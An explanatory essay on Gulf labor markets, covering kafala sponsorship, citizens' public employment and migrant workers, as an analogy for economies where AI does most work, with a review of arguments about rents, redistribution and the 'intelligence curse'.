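# Gulf labor markets as an analogy for economies run by AI

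## How Gulf labor markets divide citizens from foreign workers

The Gulf states are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their economies depend largely on oil and gas. Citizens have mostly worked for the government, while foreigners do most of the work in private firms and nearly all of it in private homes. Economists call this a segmented labor market, meaning that groups of workers have different pay, rights and access to jobs, with little movement between groups. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use the Gulf as an analogy for a future in which machines do the work and people live on the proceeds. Whether the analogy holds depends on how the division between citizens and foreigners arose and what maintains it.

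Much of what scholars know about this divide comes from Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics. His account starts from rent, which in economics means income from owning or controlling something scarce, such as an oil field, beyond what it costs to keep it in production. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 (invented figures), $60 of the price is rent. A rentier state funds itself mainly from rents, usually by selling oil or gas abroad, and raises little by taxing its residents. Theories about such states go back to about 1970. In *The sociology of the Gulf rentier systems* (2010), Hertog objected that scholars had argued at length over whether rents go together with autocracy, bad institutions or slow growth, but had paid far less attention to the mechanisms that might connect them. His research on jobs and migration describes one such mechanism.

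### How the division arose

Oil money began to enlarge Gulf governments after the Second World War, and the boom that followed 1973 sped this up. Building new infrastructure and running new services took far more workers than the small national populations could supply, and few citizens had the necessary skills. Employers brought in workers from the wider Arab world and, increasingly, from South Asia. Qatar's expansion came later and was faster. It started exporting liquefied natural gas in the mid-1990s, and its labor force grew from 280,000 in 1997 to 2.1 million in 2017, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Qatarisation*.

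From the 1960s on, governments gave employers part of the control over these migrants through a sponsorship system known as kafala. In the classic version, as the historian Onn Winckler describes it in *The consequences of the GCC rentier nature on the labor markets*, each migrant has a sponsor, normally the employer, who is responsible for the entry visa, monitors the worker during the stay and approves the exit visa. If the sponsor withdraws, the worker loses the legal right to stay and must leave at once. The aim was to bring workers in quickly during a boom and send them home in a slump. In practice, many migrants stay for years, and even a foreigner born in the Gulf needs a local sponsor to live there.

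Gulf governments shared oil income with citizens mainly by hiring them. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, describes government posts with convenient working conditions, considerably higher salaries than private firms paid, and "questionable productivity". The hiring did spread wealth. Hertog wrote in 2020 that, by and large, these populations had been desperately poor two generations earlier, and a large share of them now had a middle-class life.

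### The gap in cost and the gap in rights

Why don't citizens simply take private jobs as well? Hertog gives two reasons: they cost more than foreigners, and they have more rights.

Gulf citizens cost more to hire than migrants because they have a higher reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will accept a job. Government jobs set that wage for citizens, since someone with a fair chance of a ministry job has little reason to work longer hours for less money elsewhere. A migrant's reservation wage depends on pay in the home country, and governments have issued work visas freely enough for employers to hire at close to that level. Between 2000 and 2012, the number of migrant workers grew by 5 to 16% a year, depending on the state. Hertog reports that in parts of Abu Dhabi's labor market, the premium for being a citizen could reach 600% of an equivalent foreigner's salary, which,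 taken literally, makes the citizen seven times as expensive. Abu Dhabi is the extreme case, but pay gaps were also linked to employment in Saudi Arabia, where in 2010 Saudis held a larger share of jobs in occupations where foreign pay was closer to their own.

The promise of a government job also affects what citizens study and how well they do in school. Many choose degrees in the humanities or Islamic studies that private employers do not want, and Hertog links the promise to low school achievement, particularly among male citizens. He estimated in 2020 that around 70% of young Saudis enrolled in university, perhaps the highest rate in the world. He thought that many of the programs only delayed unemployment by a few years while raising hopes of office work.

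A less obvious difference is that migrants under strict sponsorship lack citizens' rights to quit, bargain and move to a competitor. This in itself makes them attractive to employers. Managers at Kuwaiti investment companies told Hertog they were reluctant to recruit more Kuwaitis because rivals poached the ones they had. Migrants who cannot leave tend to earn less than the value of what they produce and have little reason to acquire new skills. In Saudi Arabia, wages made up only about 25% of private-sector output in 2010, less than half the usual share elsewhere.

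There is some direct evidence that the rules themselves hold wages down. In 2011 the UAE began to let migrants change employer once their contract had ended, without the old employer's consent. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, economists whose work Hertog cites, found that pay after the end of a contract rose by 10% compared with the old rules, and that moves to new employers doubled. A legal right to change employer may have much less effect in practice. Bahrain dropped the consent rule in 2008, yet in the first quarter of 2011 only 4,271 of some 454,000 foreign workers changed employer, and only 2% of those (about 85 people) did so without consent. Qatar abolished the consent requirement in 2020, after a project for which Hertog wrote the main policy paper. That paper predicted an average wage gain of 14%, according to *Reforming labour market and migration regulation in the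 GCC*, an account by his university, LSE, of the influence of his research.

### One hiring decision

An invented example shows how the two gaps combine. A warehouse needs a clerk, and any competent clerk, citizen or foreign, would add $5,000 a month to its income. A migrant will do the job for $1,500 a month. A citizen wants $4,000, because a ministry pays about that. The warehouse would profit from hiring either, but it hires the migrant because it would make $3,500 a month instead of $1,000.

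Now suppose that training a clerk costs $6,000. Sponsorship ties the migrant to the firm for two years, and over that time the firm earns 24 × $3,500 − $6,000 = $78,000. A citizen who stayed as long would earn the firm $18,000. But the citizen can quit, and if they leave for a ministry job after six months, the firm earns 6 × $1,000 − $6,000 = $0.

Both workers produce the same output, so the citizen does not lose the job through laziness or lack of skill. After years of such decisions, though, citizens will have less private-sector experience. Greater mobility for migrants would not reverse the choice alone. If it raised the migrant's pay by 10%, as in the UAE, the wage would rise to $1,650 and the citizen would still cost $2,350 more. The rest of the gap comes from open recruitment abroad and what the ministry pays.

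### Citizens who live off sponsorship

Sponsorship also lets citizens earn money from private-sector work without doing it themselves. Only a local sponsor can get permission to bring in a foreign worker, and that permission is valuable, so it yields a rent separate from oil. Some sponsors obtain visas with no job to fill, then either sell the worker on to another employer or let the worker go into the informal market in return for payments. Hertog calls these sponsors informal "brokers" and describes the trade as industrial in scale.

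A Bahraini newspaper reported in 2005 that 9,000 unemployed Bahrainis were making a living by registering fake companies to trade in labor. In Kuwait, scandals in 2013 and 2014 revealed that senior officials, including one from the ruling family, had brokered hundreds of thousands of visas. Saudi Arabia ran a campaign in 2013 against migrants who were not working for their official sponsor. More than a million foreigners left, and the trade shrank but continued. Winckler thinks private sponsors' profits explain why a system for controlling the number of foreigners increased it instead. If so, some citizens have a direct interest in the arrangement that keeps other citizens out of private jobs.

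### The division in figures, 2014 and now

Hertog reported in 2014 that about 20% of nationals in a typical country, rich or poor, held public-sector jobs. In every Gulf state except Bahrain, more nationals worked in the public sector than in the private sector. Bahrain may not have been an exception, since its official count seems to have left out the security forces. Only 36 to 51% of Gulf citizens took part in the labor market.

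The newest figures are harder to sum up. The Gulf Labour Markets and Migration (GLMM) programme, a research project, collects official statistics from all six governments, and its *GCC* series on citizens in private jobs runs to 2024 for most of the countries. A second GLMM table gives the foreign share of private-sector workers, but the UAE's share has to come from an older version that still had the country's total for 2022. The latest Saudi count, for mid-2026, comes from *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة* (2026) in the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

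| State | Citizens in private jobs, latest | Earlier count | Foreign share of private-sector workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.65 million (mid-2026) | 1.75 million (2020) | 79.7% (2024) |
| Oman | 404,716 (2024) | 352,735 (2020) | 78.0% (2024) |
| UAE | 131,883 (2024) | 34,510 (2020) | about 99% (2022) |
| Bahrain | 113,229 (2022) | 104,685 (2020) | 81.9% (2023) |
| Kuwait | 73,741 (2024) | 72,981 (2020) | 95.8% (2024) |
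| Qatar | 10,724 (2023) | 9,856 (2019) | 99.4% (2024) |

Saudi Arabia has changed most. In 2013 most working Saudis were in the public sector, but by 2025 roughly six in ten were in the private sector. Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025* gives a total of 4.1 million working Saudis, and Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026) puts 2.55 million in private jobs at the end of 2025. Oman has also shifted to a private-sector majority, with 56% of working Omanis in private jobs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 2025. In the UAE, the number of citizens in private jobs nearly quadrupled in four years, from a very low base. Kuwait and Qatar have hardly changed. In Qatar, 17% of working citizens were in private or semi-private jobs in 2023, and the government's target for 2030 is only 20%.

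Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* gives different regional figures, with 83.5% of the 5.6 million employed Gulf citizens in government jobs and 14.2% in private ones. These figures are inconsistent with the national counts. They imply that about 800,000 citizens work in the private sector across all six states, but Saudi Arabia alone registers three times as many.

The national counts are also imperfect because they record registrations rather than actual work. Governments set quotas for employing citizens, and some firms meet them by putting citizens on the payroll at a low wage and telling them to stay at home. Nobody knows how many of the new private jobs are like this. Jadwa Investment credits much of the 2025 growth in Saudis' private employment to rules reserving jobs for them in 269 professions, so the totals don't prove that citizens have become competitive with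 migrants.

Citizens have not displaced foreign workers. Between 2021 and 2024 the number of Saudis in private jobs rose by half a million, but firms hired migrants even faster, so the foreign share of private employment rose from 76.4% to 79.7%. Across the six GCC states, foreign employment grew by 9.1% a year from 2021 to 2025 and citizens' employment by 4.4%, according to figures from the GCC's statistical office reported by Muscat Daily. The trend reversed slightly in 2026, a year of war between the United States and Iran. Saudi Arabia's foreign workforce, excluding domestic workers, fell by 16,000 in the three months to June, mostly through lost construction jobs, according to *Saudi’s expat workforce shrinks for the first time* (Martin, 2026).

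Citizens' attitudes toward private-sector work may be changing faster than their incentives. In an official survey in the third quarter of 2025, 95.3% of unemployed Saudis said they would work in the private sector, according to Arab News' *Saudi unemployment eases to 3.4% in Q3*. That is weak evidence, though, because no wage was stated, and the IMF found that Omanis still preferred public jobs for their security, better pay and more relaxed conditions.

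### How much of this is due to oil

Labor statistics and wage comparisons can establish the pattern and measure the gaps, but it is harder to show that rents caused either. Gulf states with more oil and gas income per citizen offer more government jobs, as Hertog's account would predict. But the richest per citizen, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, also have the highest shares of foreign workers, and six countries are too few to separate the effect of oil and gas income from that of foreign labor.

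Low participation also has other causes. Winckler puts the small number of working women first, and adds early retirement. Around 2000, Kuwaiti men in public service could retire after 20 years and women after 15. The number of Saudi women in private jobs has since risen, from about 542,000 in 2018 to 1.11 million in mid-2026, while the kingdom remained a major oil exporter. Even so, only 48.7% of working-age Saudis were in the labor force in mid-2026 (63.9% of men and 33.7% of women).

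Output per worker fell between 1990 and 2010 in every Gulf state except Oman. Hertog argues that this happened because firms with a nearly unlimited supply of cheap labor have little reason to invest in machines or training, whereas a growing shortage of workers pushed firms in other industrializing countries to invest in both. When he compared countries with high resource rents, productivity had declined in all those that relied heavily on migrants. The only two where it had grown significantly were Norway and Trinidad and Tobago, which had relatively few migrants. Two countries that differ from the Gulf in many other ways can't settle the question, but they make it hard to argue that oil income alone caused the decline, without the decision to let employers recruit abroad almost at will.

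## The argument that an AI economy would resemble the Gulf

Most Gulf citizens have a comfortable income although foreigners do most of the work in private firms. Under full automation, meaning that machines could do essentially all paid work more cheaply than people, everyone might be in a similar position. Written out in steps, the argument by analogy runs as follows:

1. Oil and gas bring Gulf governments most of their income, and few citizens have to work to produce it.
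2. Migrants do most other work, for less than citizens would accept.
3. Citizens live well anyway, because their governments share the income with them, mainly through public jobs.
4. Under full automation, AI would produce most income and do most work, for less than people could accept.
5. AI differs from oil and from migrants, but the differences don't affect whether people can live well when nobody needs their labor.
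6. So people in an AI economy could live well although nobody needs their labor.

Labor statistics broadly support the argument's assumptions about the Gulf, except that most working Saudis and Omanis now have private-sector jobs. The claim about full automation is a forecast. Most of the dispute is about step 5, because each part of the Gulf economy only loosely matches its counterpart in an AI economy.

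| In the Gulf | In an AI economy | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | All people, or the citizens of a few countries | Gulf citizens share their income with few others |
| Migrant workers | Robots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) | Migrants earn wages and send money home |
| Oil and gas income | Profits from AI, or taxes on them | A rival can build another AI model but not another gas field |
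| Government jobs | Cash payments, or sinecures (paid posts that require little or no useful work) | AI could do the office work too |

### Who draws the comparison

Hertog has written about machines replacing migrants in the Gulf, but he does not seem to have compared the Gulf to economies run by AI. Others draw that comparison using research like his.

Sami Mahroum, a researcher on innovation policy, made an early version of this argument in the World Economic Forum's *How an AI utopia would work* (2019). He argued that Arab states already own their countries' natural resources and distribute the surplus, so automation could strengthen their social contract, while it threatens the West's, which is built on wages. He imagined publicly owned machines producing most necessities by 2071, the centenary of the UAE. Greenspun, in *AI economy terminates as petrostate?* (March 2026), considered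 the extreme case in which AI and robots produce all of GDP, and concluded that the economy would resemble Kuwait's. He suggested that the US government could nationalize the 20 most successful AI companies, as oil states did with their oil industries. In ICWA's *Kuwait*, Bryn Barnard, who taught in the country for five years, calls migrants "the human equivalent of robots".

Other writers use oil states as a warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites rentier states, where a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. The "intelligence curse" is a similar worry, that states and firms living on AI income will stop investing in people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, repeats the warning but asserts that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That claim is wrong and hard to reconcile with the large Gulf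 middle class that Hertog describes. The warning should be about power, since people can be comfortable and still have no way to make a government keep paying them.

### Qatar as the hopeful case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most detailed hopeful version of the argument in *Life after work*. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. But they predict that people's income from investments, property and government transfers will grow far more than wages shrink.

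Their historical precedent is the decline of child labor. Machines made families rich enough to stop sending children to work, and governments then set up mass schooling and banned most of the work children had done. Public social spending in developed countries has also risen, from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35% now. The authors expect AI to speed up these changes until adults don't need to work either. But children could stop working because their parents still earned wages, and under full automation no one would earn wages to support others.

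Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as an example of how people might live in an AI economy. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce. Most welfare benefits are available only to citizens, who can retire early at 50 and have minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. In the AI version, trillions of digital workers take the migrants' place. Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a "very conservative" estimate of the result. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could cover Social Security's shortfalls, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year.

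They don't show their calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct, and the arithmetic works. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, and the country has about 270 million adults. Ten times the revenue would be $50 trillion. Paying every adult $150,000 would cost $40.5 trillion, leaving $9.5 trillion for everything else. Federal spending outside Social Security is now about $5.5 trillion.

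It works only if GDP rises tenfold after inflation, the number of adults and the cost of the rest of government stay near present levels, and the income arises where the US government can tax it. The assumption that tax revenue keeps pace with GDP fits worst with the rest of the essay. Payroll taxes, which fall on wages, bring in about a third of federal revenue, and much of the income tax comes from wages too. If payroll taxes disappeared and all other revenue still grew tenfold, the government would collect about $33 trillion, less than the payments alone would cost. Congress would have to tax profits, capital or AI use much more heavily than it does now.

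Defenders of the estimate can reply that tenfold is a minimum. With GDP at thirty times its present level, the government could make the same payments while taking less than a third of the share of GDP it takes today. That would make the tax problem much easier, but somebody would still have to pass the taxes. Qatar's government didn't face this problem, because its money comes mainly from gas.

### Is AI the oil or the migrants?

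*Life after work* explains Qatari prosperity by the large migrant workforce and the limits on who can claim benefits, and leaves out gas. Oil and gas account for 155 billion of the 199 billion riyals in revenue expected in Qatar's 2026 budget, or 78%, according to its Government Communications Office. Eldakruri and Senyurek (2025), in *Evaluating the Economic Feasibility of Labor Replacement Through Robotics and Automation*, put the labor force at 2.13 million, 94.4% of it foreign. That leaves about 120,000 Qataris, so the expected oil and gas revenue comes to roughly $350,000 for each Qatari in the labor force.

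The war of 2026 showed how much Qatar depends on this income. Its large migrant workforce could not make up for the exports the country lost. The World Bank (2026) reported that by March the Strait of Hormuz, which carries almost all of Qatar's oil and gas exports, was largely unusable. Iranian attacks also knocked out 17% of the country's capacity to export liquefied natural gas. Government revenue in the first quarter was 23.5% lower than a year before, and oil and gas made up about 9.8 billion of the 11.6 billion riyals lost (calculated from Maher and Abouhassira, 2026). Spending fell by only 3.7%, which left a deficit of 10.3 billion riyals. The IMF projects that Qatar's economy will shrink by 8.6% in 2026.

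Migrants do raise Qataris' standard of living, but in a different way. In the last quarter of 2025 the government spent 56.9 billion riyals, including 17.6 billion on salaries, the Qatar News Agency reported. Gas revenue funds most of those salaries, and cheap foreign labor lets recipients do more with the money, such as hire cooks and drivers and buy new houses. Citizens who own firms or sponsor workers also profit directly.

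The analogy's prediction therefore depends on which role AI plays. If AI resembles only the oil, a narrow industry would earn a great deal of money while people kept ordinary jobs in the rest of the economy. Norway, which has large oil and gas income but relatively few migrants, would then be a better comparison than Qatar. A government might still choose to draw people out of private work by offering them easy public jobs.

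If AI resembles only the Gulf's migrant workers, labor becomes cheap but the government doesn't automatically receive new revenue. The gains go to firms' owners and customers. A Gulf state with many low-paid workers but no oil income would have to tax firms to pay its ministries' salaries.

Under full automation, AI would have to play the roles of both oil and migrant workers. Saudi Arabia can reserve a profession for citizens without pumping any less oil, but a government living on AI income would reduce that income if it kept AI out of certain jobs. Such a government would also find it harder to bring people back into work. A Gulf citizen who turns down a clerk's job at a migrant's wage could take it if ministries paid less, and could ask for higher pay if the government issued fewer visas. But if a machine did the clerk's job for $50 a month (an invented figure), no one could live on a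 competitive wage.

### Wages, profits and depletion

Migrants in the Gulf are paid, though badly, and send part of their earnings to their families abroad. In 2012 employees' pay came to 32% of the UAE's GDP outside oil and government. AI systems are paid no wages, so the citizens of an AI economy could in principle keep this share too, which makes the hopeful version of the argument stronger than the Gulf example suggests. They would still have to pay for chips, electricity and the use of the AI. A country that rents its AI from a foreign company sends the fee abroad, much like remittances, but to shareholders in a rich country instead of households in a poor one. Naufal (2025), in *Navigating the AI Revolution*, warns that the migrants' home countries could suffer if automation in the Gulf reduces remittances.

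Competition may be a more serious problem, because it could remove the rent. A cheap oil field keeps yielding rent because nobody can copy it. If an AI system does a task for $10 of computing and charges $70, a rival with a similar system can charge $60, and another $50. The price may eventually settle near $10, which would benefit customers but leave little profit for a government to nationalize or tax.

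One reply is that chips, power stations, land or minerals would become the scarce resources instead, and their owners would collect the rent. Another is that a society doesn't become poorer because its goods get cheaper, and a government can tax sales or computing instead of profits. *Position* proposes such a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Both replies are reasonable, but the second weakens the analogy. A state that taxes thousands of competing firms isn't a rentier state in the usual sense, because it needs those firms to do well and they can bargain with it. Ordinary people who no longer work might have no such leverage, so the political warning could still apply even if the comparison with oil income fails.

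Unlike AI, oil also runs out. Greenspun points out that Kuwait is less rich per person than it once was, apparently because a growing population shares the oil income among more people. He concludes that a country heading for an AI economy should limit immigration. His conclusion depends on AI income being as fixed as the income from an oil field. If computing capacity can grow faster than the population, each person's share can grow too.

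However, a government that expects its oil to run out or lose its value has a reason to prepare citizens for other work, while a government living on AI might never face that pressure. But AI income isn't permanent either. Chips become obsolete within years, so their owners have to keep reinvesting, whereas a gas field produces for decades. Income can also stop before a resource runs out. Repairs are expected to keep the damaged part of Qatar's gas capacity offline for three to five years, and an enemy could attack data centers too.

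### Who would count as a citizen?

Qatar's system is generous partly because it excludes most of the people who live there. Barnett and colleagues compare all of humanity to Qatari citizens, but they calculate payments only for American adults, and they say the risk of destitution is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". If AI income arises mostly in the United States and a few other countries, the analogy gives a Bangladeshi no claim to a share of it. She might be worse off than today's migrants, because the Gulf needs their labor. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* makes a related point about trade: if robots can make everything, poor countries lose low-wage manufacturing as a path out of poverty.

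The divide could also fall within a rich country, between citizens and noncitizens. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a group, whether or not they work. The law professor Jennifer Gordon warns in *UBI and Immigrants* that if only citizens receive it, they could leave unpleasant jobs to noncitizens. She calls the result "a version of a Gulf state". Her scenario requires some jobs to remain for people, so it fits partial automation better than full automation.

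The best answer to the worry about poor countries is that cheap goods and software cross borders. If competition pushes the price of AI close to its cost, a clinic in Dhaka can buy the same medical advice as one in Boston. But that competition also removes the profits that were supposed to fund $150,000 for each American. Low prices would spread the gains more widely but leave governments with less to hand out, whereas large rents would make it easier to pay people in the countries that collect them. Anyone defending the hopeful version has to explain how everyone would get enough from either low prices or payments funded by rents. Qatar's example doesn't help with this, because its gas revenue was never meant to be shared with the world.

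### Replacing the Gulf's migrants with machines

The Gulf states may also make part of the analogy literal by replacing foreign workers with AI and robots. In *The future of migrant work in the GCC*, a note from about 2019, Hertog expected this to happen gradually because low-skilled migrant labor is so cheap. Customers' preferences might slow it further. He thought some of the apparent overstaffing in shops and hotels could reflect a local preference for having people at hand to pack groceries or carry luggage.

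Other conditions favor automation. Gulf firms had adopted so little technology that many jobs, notably in construction, would be easy to automate once doing so became profitable. Migrants seldom have unions that could resist. Quotas for hiring citizens raise the cost of labor, which gives firms a reason to replace many low-skilled migrants with a few skilled ones who can run the machines. Hertog also cites a McKinsey estimate that more than 93% of the potential labor savings in the UAE lay in jobs held by foreigners. Growth in the migrants' home countries would encourage automation by making them more expensive to hire, but automation elsewhere could lower wages and send more people to the Gulf. On balance, he expected the Gulf to employ fewer but more skilled migrants, though he called his ideas hypotheses. Up to 2025, however, the number of foreign workers kept growing quickly.

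*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Qatarʼs Labor Market*, published by the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence and written during the COVID-19 pandemic, estimates how much labor AI could save in Qatar. The center's researchers took descriptions of about 20,000 work tasks from a US government database and measured how closely each resembled the text of AI patents. They then matched the tasks to jobs in Qatar and concluded that AI could automate 46.5% of them. The labor saved would equal that of 670,064 full-time foreign workers and 49,764 full-time Qataris. These figures are totals of hours worked, and the center states that they do not represent jobs that would disappear.

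A weakness of the method is that a task can resemble a patent even when no machine can do it more cheaply than a migrant. Relative to the labor force figures above, the savings come to about a third of foreigners' work and two fifths of Qataris'. The comparison is rough, but the difference is plausible because AI mainly affects office work, and the center lists government among the sectors whose staff will need support.

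Eldakruri and Senyurek simulated the use of robots in Qatar up to 2030 and estimated a much smaller effect, with about 3.2% of workers displaced. Their result deserves little weight. They put displacement in logistics at 2.1% in one place and 19.2% in another, and their printed equation implies that firms want more workers when wages rise relative to the price of robots, the reverse of what one would expect. Naufal thinks AI will probably displace migrants in routine jobs but offers no estimate, because the available data don't allow a robust one.

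Companies and governments have moved faster than the research. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced that it had begun "recruiting" AI agents. Selected agents go through probation and performance reviews, their developers are paid according to the value the agents deliver, and humans remain accountable for decisions. Semafor connected the plan with the UAE's population of about 1.3 million citizens and 10 million foreigners, and noted that G42 could use foreign talent without paying for visas or relocation. The developers' pay is a small real example of AI fees replacing migrants' wages. In June, Zawya's *Innovo, FieldAI deploy general-purpose robots at Mideast building sites* reported a partnership to use robots for manual work, which will start with a $462 million housing project in Dubai.

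There is little sign yet that AI has had a broad effect on jobs in the Gulf. According to recruitment data in TradeArabia's *AI hiring gains pace in Gulf, though most industries lag* (2026), the share of professional vacancies in the Gulf that ask for AI skills has nearly tripled in four years, but AI has not meaningfully changed hiring in much of the economy. Still, Abigael (2026) reports in *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* that many UAE workers who use AI fear it will take their jobs.

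Citizens may have as much reason to worry as migrants. ORF Middle East (2026) notes that the UAE is steering its citizens into administrative and white-collar jobs in private firms, the kind that AI now threatens most. In April 2026 the UAE's rulers also announced that half of the government's sectors and services would run on AI agents within two years, and that they would judge ministers partly on how fast those ministers adopted the agents (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). A similar two-year program for private firms followed in May (Dubai Media Office, *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*). The government plan promises training for all federal employees and lower operating costs. If ministries keep people whose tasks the agents have taken over, more public jobs will become sinecures. If they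 hire fewer people, citizens will lose the main way the state has shared its oil income with them.

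## Comparisons of oil states: when rulers share the wealth

Gulf citizens live comfortably because their rulers share the oil money, but rulers of some other oil states have kept it. Political scientists have made opposite predictions about which to expect. Rentier state theory, which scholars based largely on the Middle East, predicts that rulers will use schools, clinics and other benefits to keep the population quiet. Formal models of rulers' self-interest predict that they will neglect the population, because a small elite that lives on oil gains little from a healthy, educated workforce, and educated citizens may organize against it.

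In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) try to reconcile the two predictions. They argue that oil makes generosity affordable, but that rulers also need a political reason to be generous, such as an organized mass movement that could overthrow them.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person in resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 and stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89. *Position* wrongly attributes abject poverty to Oman, though the description does fit Equatorial Guinea.

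The two measures differ, since infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday and child mortality normally counts all deaths before the fifth. Using the same measure for both countries would only widen the gap in 2010. A bigger problem is that Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's boom started in the mid-1990s, so Oman's government had over 25 more years to spend oil revenue on clinics. The comparison shows that countries with similar oil rents can have very different living conditions, but it doesn't establish the cause.

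### How a revolt changed Oman

Oman's own history is better evidence about causes, because the oil income arrived several years before the generous spending began. Sultan Said had oil revenue from the mid-1960s and refused to share it. In his 1968 budget, he gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling led to rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats.

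Even so, an uprising began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and in 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country. The rebels' main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew. By 1970 a second group was attacking towns in the rest of Oman, and British diplomats feared an imminent takeover. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

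Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971 and grew another 70% in 1972. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos used oil income to pay for these services and to expand the army. Defense and security still took 45% of spending in 1975, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

Confidential British reports describe Qaboos as convinced that Oman's stability depended on rapid development, and Eibl and Hertog see no reason why diplomats would have flattered him in private. But British advisers wanted development too, and rivalry within the ruling family may have affected his choices. So Eibl and Hertog also looked at the other Gulf monarchies. Rulers there expanded welfare rapidly after waves of postwar unrest, even where there was no colonial presence or palace coup.

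### Which threats make rulers generous

To find out whether this happens outside the Gulf, Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world from 1950 on. They used the Varieties of Democracy dataset, which rates movements against the political system from 0 to 4, and counted a country as threatened if these movements were rated 3 (a "substantial threat to the regime") or higher. They separated movements seeking to take over the central government from separatist movements. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

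For each threatened country, they then estimated what would have happened without the threat. They extracted the trends shared by countries that faced no such threat, measured how closely the threatened country had followed each trend before the threat, and used this to project its later path. The effect of the threat is the actual outcome minus the projected one. To use invented figures, if the projected share of teenagers in secondary school is 30% and the actual share is 45%, the effect is 15 percentage points. Eibl and Hertog averaged these effects over the 15 years after a threat began.

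| Type of state and threat | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrollment | Secondary enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, threat to central government | +0.25 (14) | +0.22 (16) | +9.7 points (7) | +15.0 points (9) |
| Oil-rich, separatist threat | +0.06 (5) | +0.36 (5) | −8.9 points (3) | +0.4 points (4) |
| Oil-poor, threat to central government | −0.01 (16) | −0.09 (16) | −5.9 points (8) | −0.5 points (13) |
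| Oil-poor, separatist threat | +0.05 (7) | −0.12 (7) | +11.5 points (4) | −5.5 points (6) |

The number of threatened countries behind each estimate is in parentheses. The equality scores run from 0, where at least three quarters of people lack access to decent basic services, to 4, where fewer than 5% do.

Only oil-rich states whose central government was under threat improved on all four measures. The gain of a quarter of a point on the equality scale is modest, but the 15-point gain in secondary enrollment is large. Separatist threats had mixed effects. In oil-rich states, access to education became more equal but primary enrollment fell, while in oil-poor states primary enrollment rose and secondary enrollment fell. Eibl and Hertog had not expected separatism to bring consistent gains, because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. They also looked at ideology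 and found that the gains followed leftist movements, which usually demand redistribution. Religious and right-wing movements had no clear effect, although there were few of them.

Revolts don't happen at random, and bad public services can cause them. Eibl and Hertog argue that this should make their estimates too low, since a country whose services were getting worse would have to reverse that decline before it could show any gain. A second method, which treated oil income as a matter of degree, gave broadly similar results, except on primary schooling. The estimates still rest on 7 to 16 countries, and they leave out government jobs, the main way Gulf rulers share oil income, because few countries have comparable data on them.

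### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, use Eibl and Hertog's research in a much more pessimistic argument about AI:

1. States and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people earn them money, and people can threaten their power through votes or revolt.
2. A state that lives on oil doesn't need its people's earnings, so it has less reason to invest in them.
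3. When AI does most work more cheaply than people, states and companies will live on income from AI.
4. AI will also replace soldiers and officials, so people will lose most of their power to threaten anyone.
5. States and companies will therefore stop investing in people, who will no longer be able to support themselves.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one that affects oil states, since AI keeps improving and doesn't run out. Competition could make it worse, because a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a UBI might fall behind states that didn't.

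To support the claim about oil states, they quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil-rich rulers will, all else being equal, form "narrow kleptocratic coalitions". But Eibl and Hertog took this premise from earlier theory and write that their design cannot test it. They compared threatened oil states with unthreatened countries, and did not ask whether unthreatened oil states do worse than states without oil.

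Most other statistical studies find that oil goes with worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out a common flaw. Suppose oil triples a poor country's GDP and its hospitals improve somewhat. A study that controls for GDP compares those hospitals with the ones in countries that reached the same income without oil. The oil state looks worse, even though oil improved its hospitals. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves human development.

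A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* also rejected the standard story about oil and objected that Norway and Congo, two of the series' examples, differ in too many other ways. The reply cited well-known research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. That research makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that neglect usually follows.

### Can people rely on the threat of revolt?

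Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt made Gulf rulers share their oil income. They give three reasons not to count on the same happening with AI: the incentive to neglect people remains, rulers can take concessions back, and AI will strengthen surveillance and armed force.

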